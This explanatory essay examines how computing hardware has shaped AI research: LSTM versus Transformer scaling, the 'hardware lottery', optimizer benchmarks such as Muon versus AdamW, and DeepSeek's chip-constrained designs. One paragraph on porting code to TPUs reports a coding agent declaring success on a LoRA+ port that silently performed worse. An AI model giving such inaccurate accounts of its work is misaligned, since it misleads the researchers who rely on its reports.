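Gundlach and colleagues then trained networks of different sizes, from 1.6 million weights to 29 million for Transformers and about 20 million for LSTMs. A Transformer with the older techniques improved with compute at the same rate as a current one, so those techniques give about the same percentage saving at any size. The LSTM network improved more slowly. When the removable part of the loss was 3.4, the LSTM network needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. When it was 2.5, the LSTM network needed 29 times as much. The team extended the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

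| Change | Reduction in compute at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's balance of size and text | 352-fold |
| Kaplan's balance to Hoffmann's | 3.7-fold |
| All the other improvements | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

So two changes account for nearly all of the gain, and both matter far more at large scale than at small. At 10^16 FLOP, all the decade's improvements together might have given only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would give in ten years.

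The large figures depend on a bold extrapolation. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the team extended the LSTM scaling curve by a factor of more than 100,000. A small error in its slope would change the result greatly. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large Transformers and almost no time on large LSTM networks, which might do better with similar effort. The finding that the advantage grows with scale is more secure than the figure of 352.

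### What a test in 1993 could have shown

If an improvement matters mainly at large scale, a small computer may not reveal it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme formula for this:

capability = (A or T, whichever is smaller) × T

Suppose a researcher has a compute budget of T = 10, and algorithm quality rises from A = 100 to A = 1,000. Capability stays at 10 × 10 = 100, so the better algorithm makes no difference. With T = 10,000, the same improvement raises capability from 1 million to 10 million.

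The measured curves for Transformers and LSTM networks are less extreme, but they suggest something similar for the 1990s. A Sparc 10 running for a month could do about 2.6 × 10^13 FLOP. If both of Gundlach's curves are extended down to that level, the Transformer would have needed about half as much compute as the LSTM to reach the same loss. With equal compute, its loss would have been only about 3% lower. The curves are not reliable at that level, because the team fitted them to longer runs, but a poor choice of step size could have erased a difference that small. The Transformer also has the practical advantage of processing all the words of a training text in parallel, which would not have helped on a single processor.

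Someone who ran this test in 1993 could reasonably have reported that the new design was not worth the trouble. Nobody ran it, since the Transformer dates from 2017, so the field did not reject a good idea in this case. But the test makes it harder to blame researchers of the period for trusting their own experiments, because a careful person could test a method fairly on the best available workstation, find little benefit and be wrong about its value.

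Hardware may also have influenced which improvements people looked for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may have found so many methods that work best at large scale because they were increasing compute at the time. If computers had stopped improving in 2012, researchers might have found more methods that help small networks. This seems plausible, and the chess programmers of the 1990s, who had to get the most from slow desktops, worked in similar conditions. But nobody has measured how many methods for small networks remain undiscovered.

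### Better text or better networks?

Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training text. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he thought new algorithms had recently begun to matter more. In September 2026, Patel and Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined network designs and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, trained networks with up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Better text reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better designs 3.7-fold.

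Patel and Han think work on network design mainly made larger amounts of compute usable, by preventing failures that occur only in big networks or long runs, so they do not conclude that it mattered less. Small-scale experiments that measure savings miss that benefit. Better text probably also helps small networks more, because they have less room for useless material.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) instead attributes progress in the most capable models mainly to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold, while improvements shared by all developers gave only a 7.5-fold gain. Individual developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed for the same ability. It also finds that technical progress had its largest effects on models below the frontier, which seems to conflict with Gundlach's result. Both results may hold if small models have gained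 mostly from better text and large ones from the Transformer, but no experiment has settled this.

Much of the improvement from better training text was unavailable in the 1990s at any computing speed, which matters when assessing the judgements made then. Developers now use trained networks to select text, and they train small models on text written by large models, which researchers in 1997 did not have.

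### Running a language model on an old computer

Using a finished model takes far less computing than training it. The model does about two operations per weight for each fragment it produces, whereas training takes about six per weight for every fragment of the training text. In December 2024 the company EXO Labs ran small language models on a personal computer with Windows 98, a 350-megahertz Pentium II processor and 128 megabytes of memory:

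| Weights | Speed |
|---|---|
| 260,000 | 39 fragments a second |
| 15 million | 1 fragment a second |
| 1 billion | 1 fragment in about two minutes |

The two smaller models, which Karpathy had trained, write simple children's stories. The largest, a version of Meta's Llama 3.2, was much too big for the computer's memory.

Training the 15-million-weight model on that computer would have taken almost 30 years. At 20 fragments of text per weight, which is close to Hoffmann's recommendation, training would take 2.7 × 10^16 FLOP, and the Pentium did about 30 million useful operations a second when it ran the model. By the same rule, the smallest model would have taken only about five days to train, but its stories are often muddled. Both models also learned from millions of stories that OpenAI's much larger models had written for the purpose, so their existence is not evidence that a programmer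 in 1998 could have produced them with enough patience.

GPT-3 would have fitted in ASCI Red's memory, since it takes up 350 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Each fragment of text needs 3.5 × 10^11 operations, so at full speed the computer could have produced about three a second, roughly as fast as a person talks. But training GPT-3 on the same computer would have taken 10,000 years.

### Was computing the missing ingredient?

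By December 2026, the strongest language models often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They can also translate, and many can discuss a photograph. Their developers use vastly more computing than researchers had in 1990, but they still rely on neural networks, backpropagation and learning from rewards, all of which were known in some form by then. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

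Success with a large computer shows only that the computer was large enough for the methods people had by then, not that the older methods lacked only computing power. Yudkowsky (2021) argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the computing power a task needs depends on how much the people building the system know, and that we know almost nothing about this relationship. Chess supports his argument, since Stockfish apparently needs only a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's computing power to play as well. Perhaps a better theory of language would likewise reduce the computing power that language models need.

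It is also hard to assign credit when compute and research labour grow together. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman wrote that if the two had grown in perfect step, nobody could tell from the record which contributed more at the margin. He thought other evidence favoured hardware, because compute had grown by many factors of ten and the number of researchers by only a few, and experiments with old and new software also supported that view. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, objected that some old methods would fail on any computer. She asked whether chatbots like Eliza, a 1960s program that rearranged its users' sentences, could compete with GPT-3 "however we scale them up".

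Kosoy's objection holds for Eliza and for several methods from the 1980s. A full table of probabilities for medical findings or word triples stays mostly empty on a computer of any size. Mark Xu replied to Kosoy that each method has a range in which extra compute helps, and that new methods often do little better than old ones within the old range but keep improving beyond it. Gundlach's curves, published four years later, look much like this. If Xu is right, it is partly a mistake to ask whether hardware or ideas deserve the credit, because an idea such as the Transformer is valuable for what it lets people do with more hardware.

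The estimates of algorithmic progress can also be used for a rough test of what today's ideas could have achieved on the computers of 1997. If the compute needed for a given ability has fallen threefold a year since 2020, training a model as good as GPT-3 now takes about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, which would have taken ASCI Red 14 years. If it has fallen tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the training would have taken about four days. The true answer could lie anywhere in that range. Even at the faster rate, a Sparc 10 would have needed at least a thousand years, so computing power was certainly one of the things an ordinary researcher of the 1990s lacked.

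Researchers also lacked text to train on, partly because of hardware limits. People used cheap personal computers to write much of the text that language models now learn from, and they published it on the web, which barely existed in 1990. Faster and cheaper hardware therefore helped to create the training data as well as making it possible to train on it.

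## How hardware shapes research choices today

Researchers in 2026 have far more computing power than those of 1990, but they still choose methods partly by what their hardware can do. GPUs run some programs much faster than others. Large experiments cost so much that researchers first test most ideas on small networks, and often never test them on larger ones. In China, American export controls also restrict which chips developers can buy. In each case, researchers may be missing a good idea or just making sensible use of the hardware they have.

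### Why GPUs suit some methods better than others

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) says that an idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks, which did badly on ordinary processors and then well on GPUs, chips designed for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same job with two processor cores and four GPUs. Hardware was only part of the reason neural networks took so long to succeed, since AlexNet also needed the ImageNet dataset and several new techniques.

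GPUs are fastest at multiplying large matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second in units that only multiply matrices, but only about 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second in its general-purpose units. Its memory delivers about 1.7 trillion 16-bit numbers a second, so a program has to use each number it fetches about 600 times to keep the matrix units busy.

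| Calculation | Operations | Numbers involved | Operations per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 | 137 billion | 50 million | about 2,700 |
| Multiply one such matrix by a list of 4,096 numbers | 34 million | 17 million | 2 |

The second calculation leaves the matrix units idle more than 99% of the time. A Transformer in training mostly does the first kind, because it processes every position in a text at once. An older recurrent network, such as an LSTM, has to finish one word before it starts the next. Training on many texts in parallel helps, but each step still has to wait for the previous one.

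Hardware also limits the use of sparse networks, in which most weights are zero. Researchers can often remove 90% of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy. If the remaining weights are scattered irregularly and the program has to use the chip's general-purpose units, it does a tenth of the multiplications at about a fifteenth of the speed, so it takes about one and a half times as long as the original network. Since 2020 Nvidia's chips have supported one regular pattern, in which two of every four weights are zero, but this removes only half the weights. Irregular sparsity is good evidence of a hardware lottery, because it reduces the arithmetic but the chip cannot use that reduction to run the network faster.

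Hooker's other example, the capsule network, is weaker evidence. Geoffrey Hinton's group proposed it in 2017 to help programs track how an object's parts fit together. Small groups of units "vote" on what the next layer should contain, and the network gives more weight to votes that agree. *Learning with Capsules* (2022), a survey, reports that both steps run slowly on standard software, which programmers have optimised for a small set of popular calculations. But nobody has shown that large capsule networks would beat convolutional ones even if both ran equally well. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to say whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

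One way to tell whether hardware held a method back is to count operations instead of hours. If the method learns more per operation than its rivals, keeps that advantage as the network grows, and still learns less per hour, the chip is probably the reason. On present evidence, this does not describe the LSTM network. Gundlach's comparison counted operations, so the LSTM network's inefficient use of chips did not affect the result, and the Transformer still learned more per operation, by a margin that grew with scale. The Transformer does suit GPUs, but that does not seem to be the only reason for its success.

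*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that researchers may be neglecting text diffusion because chips are optimised for Transformers. A text diffusion model starts with a blank or scrambled passage and improves many words at once over several passes. This is an odd example of poor hardware fit, because most such models are themselves Transformers, and filling in many words together uses a GPU better than writing them one at a time. If researchers are neglecting text diffusion, the more likely cause is the years of work developers have put into ordinary language models.

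Chip designers reinforce whatever methods are already popular. According to Hooker, a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million, takes two to three years to develop, and pays off only if people will use it for more than three years. A company would be unwise to bet that much on capsule networks, but designing for popular methods instead makes the next unusual idea more expensive to test.

### A recurrent network redesigned for GPUs

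Researchers can also change a method until it fits the chip. State-space models are recurrent networks in which each step updates a stored state h by a simple rule:

new h = a × old h + b × input

Suppose a is 0.5, b is 1, h starts at 0 and the inputs are 1, 2 and 4. Step by step, h becomes 1, then 2.5, then 5.25. The program can also calculate the last value directly, as 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 4 = 5.25, and it can write all such sums for a passage as one matrix multiplication. An LSTM network can't be computed this way because it passes its state through a curved function at every step.

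Albert Gu and Tri Dao published a state-space model called Mamba in 2023. In Mamba, a and b depend on the input, so the model can choose what to remember. The first version did not use the GPU's matrix units for this calculation. In 2024 Dao and Gu published Mamba-2, which does:

1. Divide the text into short blocks.
2. Within each block, calculate all the outputs together with matrix multiplications.
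3. Pass only the final state of each block on to the next.

Mamba-2 gave up some flexibility to suit the hardware, which was a sensible trade. It uses a single value of *a* for a whole group of state entries, while Mamba had a separate one for each. The central calculation ran two to eight times as fast as a result, which made a much larger state practical, and Mamba-2 did better than Mamba in the paper's tests for the same training time.

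State-space models appeal to developers because their computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, while a Transformer's grows with the square of that length. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Nvidia on models of up to 72 billion weights that combine Mamba layers, which are state-space layers, with Transformer attention layers. Recurrence has therefore returned to large language models, in the one form that researchers have managed to express as matrix multiplication. Recurrent networks that cannot be rewritten this way remain slow to train. They are a natural place to look for neglected ideas, but someone would first have to show that they learn more per operation.

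### Moving a program to other chips

A researcher whose method suits Nvidia's chips badly could try another company's, if the software worked there. Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023), in *The Grand Illusion*, tested this with about 65 functions from each of the three main programming libraries for neural networks. They ran them on an Nvidia GPU and on a TPU, Google's own chip for neural networks. These shares of the functions failed completely or in part:

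| Library | GPU | TPU |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

The 20 most used functions in PyTorch, the most popular library in research, failed on the TPU about as often as its other functions. Of the PyTorch functions that ran on both the GPU and the TPU, 81% were more than ten times slower on the TPU. The tests were tiny, so fixed overhead, such as preparing the program for the chip, may explain much of that slowdown, but it doesn't explain the failures.

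For *Mind the Gap* (2025), Wen, Ma and colleagues split about 4,000 real PyTorch networks into pieces, recombined them into 100,000 artificial networks and ran these on chips from five companies. AMD's chip accelerated as many basic operations as Nvidia's, and its results agreed with Nvidia's 99.8% of the time. Intel's agreed 99.6% of the time. Huawei's chip lacked 17% of the operations and agreed 95% of the time, while Apple's lacked 34% and agreed 86% of the time. Random combinations probably cause more trouble than standard networks would, but researchers testing new designs also use unusual combinations. Many of the missing operations were for sparse networks and training, so the gaps affected new research more than routine use.

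Programming agents have since made moving code between chips much cheaper. In *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Code move ten small PyTorch research projects from Nvidia GPUs to TPUs. Eight kept the original program's main result. The typical project took the agent about two hours and cost $10 in usage charges, with two or three human interventions. Of 70 attempts, 53 failed, 26 of them without an error message. The team had favoured projects without obvious obstacles, so harder ones would probably do worse. On newer or less common chips, agents also struggle with the makers' own software. *KernelGenBench* (2026) reports crashes on chips from the Chinese company Iluvatar, as well as missing features that affected at least 10 of 110 operations.

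Silent failures are dangerous for research because they can make a good idea look bad. One of the ten projects was LoRA+, a method for adapting a language model with little computation, which scores 0.9 percentage points higher than its predecessor on a language test. The moved program matched the original on one TPU chip, but on four chips it scored 1.6 points lower, even though it ran to the end and the agent reported success. The original program limits the size of the combined correction from 32 examples. On four chips, a library instead limited the correction from each chip's eight examples before combining them, which probably slowed the learning. Anyone trying LoRA+ for the first time on that system would have concluded that it was worse than its predecessor.

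The same project also shows how easily people can mistake a software problem for a limit of the chip. With the older software for running PyTorch on TPUs, one LoRA+ experiment kept the TPU busy 11% of the time and cost almost as much as on the GPU. With software that Google and Meta released in October 2026, the experiment kept the TPU busy 88% of the time and cost 25% less than on the GPU.

It is still sensible for most researchers to stay with Nvidia, because porting takes time away from working on their ideas. But easier porting helps show what they have missed by staying. If agents move many unusual methods to other chips and some run much faster there, that will directly support Hooker's suspicion.

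### Testing a better optimizer

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's weights. For years, nearly all language model developers used one called AdamW, which adjusts the step for each weight separately. Others repeatedly announced replacements that they said trained a network 1.4 to 2 times as fast, but few large developers adopted them. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*.

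One of the best-known replacements is Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. Muon treats the weights between two layers as one matrix. If recent gradients would change this matrix strongly in one direction and weakly in another, Muon makes the changes about equally strong, so the network also learns from the weak signals. The exact calculation is slow on GPUs, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. In a simple version, each round replaces a strength s with 1.5s − 0.5s³. Over four rounds, a strength of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999.

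Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on language models of 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. They also varied the amount of text from the recommended 20 fragments per weight to eight times as much. The settings of each optimizer, such as the step size, matter greatly, so they chose them in three stages:

1. On small models, change one setting at a time and keep any change that helps, until nothing helps any more.
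2. On models of up to 520 million weights, adjust only the settings whose best values depend on size.
3. Fit a formula to the best values and use it to choose the settings for 1.2 billion weights.

The study measured an optimizer's speed-up over AdamW by comparing how much training text each needs to reach the same loss. If AdamW would need 13 billion tokens to reach the loss that another optimizer reaches with 10 billion, the speed-up is 1.3.

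| Optimizer | Announced speed-up | Up to 520 million weights | 1.2 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2 | little or none | not tested |
| Mars | 2 | less than about 1.2 | not tested |
| Soap | 1.4 | 1.3 to 1.4 | about 1.1 |
| Muon | 2 | 1.3 to 1.4 | about 1.1 |

Many of the announced gains came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Several groups had copied its settings from the GPT-3 paper, and correcting the step size alone made AdamW train a 100-million-weight model twice as fast. Developers who ignored the announcements were therefore mostly right. At 1.2 billion weights, Muon no longer improved the average score on practical tests, and the team predicted from its fitted curves that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

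### What happened to Muon at larger scale

That prediction has not held up well. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the gains shrink when researchers choose the wrong settings for larger models. With rules they derived for adjusting the settings to a network's width and depth, Muon, Soap and a third optimizer stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. With unsuitable rules, the advantage quickly disappeared. They point out that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute, so a small error in the settings can hide a real gain.

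Kaiyue Wen, who led the original study, also found a way to keep the gain. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), Wen, Dang and colleagues held the overall size of each weight matrix constant during training, and Muon was again 20% to 30% faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion weights. The new version also did better in a test at 8 billion weights, though the team chose both sets of settings by hand.

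Evidence from larger models is stronger. At Nvidia, Khona and colleagues found that Muon and Soap beat AdamW on models with many billions of weights, trained on trillions of fragments of text. One reason they found, which small trials would miss, is that AdamW learned less well when it processed a very large batch of text before each change to the weights, while the other two still worked at 100 million fragments per batch. Developers with thousands of chips want such large batches so that all the chips have work. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek now uses Muon for most parts of its network because the network learns faster and more stably.

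Batch size also changes the proportion of extra computation Muon requires, because its extra calculation happens once per batch and depends on the size of the matrices, not the amount of text. For a square matrix with m rows and a batch of B fragments, five rounds of the approximation increase the arithmetic by a fraction of about 5m/B. With 1,000 rows, the increase is 1% for a batch of 500,000 fragments and 50% for a batch of 10,000. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares small networks on a single chip. Muon did better in every comparison with equal data, but its own calculations used more than half of the training time, and AdamW did better on language when both had equal time. The result is correct for that equipment but is not a reliable guide for a large developer.

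The overhead does not always disappear at scale, though. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), which covers image and video generators of up to 15 billion weights, Muon gave better final quality at every size, but AdamW reached intermediate loss levels in less wall-clock time. Better programming may reduce this overhead, as it did for language models.

Small trials have therefore led people to overrate some optimizers and underrate others. They made several weak methods look twice as good as AdamW, and they suggested that a good one would stop helping just beyond the largest size tested. An advantage that grows over three or four sizes, with each version carefully tuned, is a better sign of a neglected idea than any single small test, even if the method loses at the smallest size.

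### What university researchers can afford

Such a series of tests takes a lot of computing time. The usual formula assumes six operations per weight per fragment. By that estimate, the shortest run in Wen's study, with 130 million weights, takes about an hour and a half on one H100 doing useful work at 40% of its top speed. The longest, with 1.2 billion weights and 193 billion fragments, takes about 40 days on the same chip, or five days on eight chips.

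In 2024 Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed academic researchers about their equipment and measured what it could do. Training Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, originally took three days on 64 GPUs. Khandelwal's group found that with well-chosen software settings, four GPUs could train it in 18 days. A student with four GPUs could therefore train one such model, but fifty runs to compare optimizers would take about two and a half years.

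The size of the computing budget can change which method performs best. A group at the Swiss university EPFL compared optimizers at about the same time as Wen and colleagues and ranked Mars above Muon. Wen's team suspects that differences in equipment largely explain the disagreement. If so, each group may have found the best optimizer for its own computers. The EPFL experiments seem to have run mostly on one to eight GPUs, where small batches are convenient. Batches of 20,000 to 100,000 fragments give noisy gradients, and Mars reduces that noise. Wen's group used 128 TPU chips, roughly equal to 12 H100s, and batches of at least 400,000 fragments.

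Budgets also seem to affect which subjects academics study. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu, Neil Thompson and colleagues reported that academic-only teams had become less common in research that needs a lot of computing, especially on large general-purpose models, while academics were increasingly working with trained models that companies had released. Both trends coincide with the growing gap in computing power, but high salaries in industry could also explain them.

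Working with a released model is often a good choice. A student can study what the model has learned, or find a way to adapt it with less computation, as the inventors of LoRA+ did. But a released model doesn't help someone with a new kind of network, which has to be trained from scratch. Experiments with donated computing power are the best way to learn how much limited hardware affects research choices. In Wen's study, for example, most of the authors were at Stanford and Google supplied the chips. If many groups changed their subjects after receiving similar help, their earlier choices probably resulted from their budgets, but one group's experience is too little evidence to tell.

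Companies also test ideas on small models first. Zhao, Deng and colleagues report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) that DeepSeek tries each technique on small models, adjusts it slightly on large ones and then combines all the techniques in a single full training run. Before using 8-bit numbers in its main model, it tested them on models with 16 billion and 230 billion weights. No ordinary university group can afford the larger test, so university researchers are less likely to retry an idea that fails at a billion weights.

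### DeepSeek-V3

A limited supply of chips constrained DeepSeek. It trained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules. The H800's matrix units are as fast as the H100's, but the links between chips in the same machine carry 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. DeepSeek had designed a network that could connect 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that policy and regulation kept the number deployed to just over two thousand.

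| Limit | DeepSeek's answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for earlier text | Store it in compressed form | 70 KB per fragment, against 516 KB for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B |
| Total arithmetic | Use 37 billion of the 671 billion weights for each fragment | 250 billion operations per fragment in training, against 2,448 billion for Llama |
| Arithmetic speed and memory | Use 8-bit numbers for most multiplications | Half the memory of 16-bit numbers; less than 0.25% loss of accuracy in tests |
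| Links between machines | Send each fragment to at most four machines | At most half the traffic of the worst case |

When a Transformer writes, it uses every earlier token, or fragment of text. To avoid repeating work, it normally stores two lists of numbers for each token in every layer. DeepSeek-V3 stores one much shorter list and reconstructs what it needs from that. The short list has 576 two-byte numbers in each of 61 layers, or 70,272 bytes per token, compared with about 4 megabytes for the full lists. Llama saves memory by letting groups of attention units share lists. For a document of 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3 needs about 7 gigabytes and Llama needs 52, while an H800 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory. The short list also makes DeepSeek-V3 faster, because a model that writes one token at a time spends most of its time reading numbers from memory.

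DeepSeek-V3 uses only some of its weights to process each fragment of text. Most of its weights belong to small networks called experts. In each layer that contains experts, one expert processes every fragment, and the model selects eight more out of 256 for each fragment. The main training run took about 54 days on 2,048 chips. At the same efficiency, a model that needed as much arithmetic per fragment as Llama would have taken about 17 months on those chips.

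**Low precision.** An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so one very large number in a table could force the program to round many small ones to zero. DeepSeek scales the numbers in blocks, typically 128 at a time, so a very large number affects only its own block. The chip also keeps too few digits when it adds up the products, so the program has to move partial sums to the general-purpose units, which takes time.

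**Routing.** The 256 experts sit on eight machines of eight chips each. Links inside a machine are about four times as fast as the network between machines. If several of a fragment's experts are on the same machine, the fragment crosses the slow network to that machine once, and the fast links distribute it. DeepSeek therefore limits each fragment to experts on at most four machines. This rule can stop a fragment from reaching the experts that would suit it best.

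### Did scarcity distort the design?

Little of this design depends on the H800's particular weakness. The H100 has the same amount of memory and the same matrix units, so compressed memory and 8-bit numbers would help there too. The routing rule would be at least as useful on H100s, because their internal links are even faster relative to the network. The clearest response to the weaker links was not to split individual matrix multiplications among chips during training. The small number of chips probably mattered more, since it gave DeepSeek a strong reason to reduce the total arithmetic.

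If developers with plenty of chips also adopt a method, it was probably a good idea and not just a way of coping with shortage. Selective activation clearly meets this test. Nvidia's experimental model has 72 billion weights, with 512 experts in each expert layer, and uses about 8 billion weights for each fragment. It is less clear whether the routing rule meets the test. To show that the rule did harm, someone with a faster network would have to train the same model without it and get a better result for the same amount of arithmetic.

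DeepSeek also described a promising number format that it did not use. Its engineers based the format on logarithms so that chips could send each other less data. In tests on models with about 7 billion weights, the 8-bit version was more accurate than the usual 8-bit formats. But GPUs calculate logarithms slowly, and converting the numbers could have added 50% to 100% to communication time. Zhao and colleagues recommend that chip designers add circuits for this kind of conversion. Like LeCun's group, which had ruled out a larger digit reader in 1990, they said that hardware was the obstacle, which makes the decision easy to revisit when the hardware changes.

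A design that suits one chip can also be inefficient on others. V4-Flash, the smaller model in DeepSeek's next series, stores its experts' weights as 4-bit numbers. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running it on older AMD chips that have no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. The program has to unpack the numbers before computing with them, which is one of the main sources of overhead.

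### DeepSeek on Huawei's chips

DeepSeek has also begun to use Chinese chips. In December 2026 it published the software it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model to customers on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The model already handles a large amount of customer traffic on these chips, according to company figures in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026). A typical request contains about 98,000 fragments of text, and the model starts answering after 0.28 seconds and then writes about 138 fragments a second.

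The quick start depends on storing text that the system has already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation. On average, this text makes up 97.2% of each request, so the chips have to process only about 2,800 new fragments. Storing so much text is far easier when each fragment takes up little memory.

To achieve this, DeepSeek's engineers rewrote the code for basic calculations, communication between chips and scheduling. That effort is worthwhile for a popular model but not for a student's unusual network, so the gaps that *Mind the Gap* found may close first for methods that are already successful. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe the arrangement as an exchange, because DeepSeek cannot buy all the computing power it needs and Huawei needs a leading developer to show that its chips work. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology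 by 2028, or even 2027.

In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. DeepSeek's success in handling customer traffic does not contradict this, because running a finished model is easier than training one.

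Supply is a bigger obstacle than software. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is about 40 times what DeepSeek used to train V3, but only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, by Epoch AI's estimate of the same month. This compares two sites, not two countries, though Horinger is one of the largest in China.

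Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-speed memory for its chips as Huawei, and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028, it expects Nvidia's lead in memory to shrink to 11 times and its lead in computing power per gigabyte to grow to 9 times. Together, those figures mean Huawei's chip output would provide about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

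A shortage of memory may push Chinese developers towards different designs from those that suited a shortage of arithmetic. Selective activation saves arithmetic, but the system still has to store every expert. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, more than the memory of eight H800s, while Llama 3.1 405B would take 405. Four-bit weights reduce the problem, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes further compression of the attention memory. If chip supply is distorting research in China, some methods should work well in small tests there but need too much memory to use, and developers with more memory should later adopt them. Such cases would be unusually easy to find because DeepSeek regularly publishes what it rejected and why.
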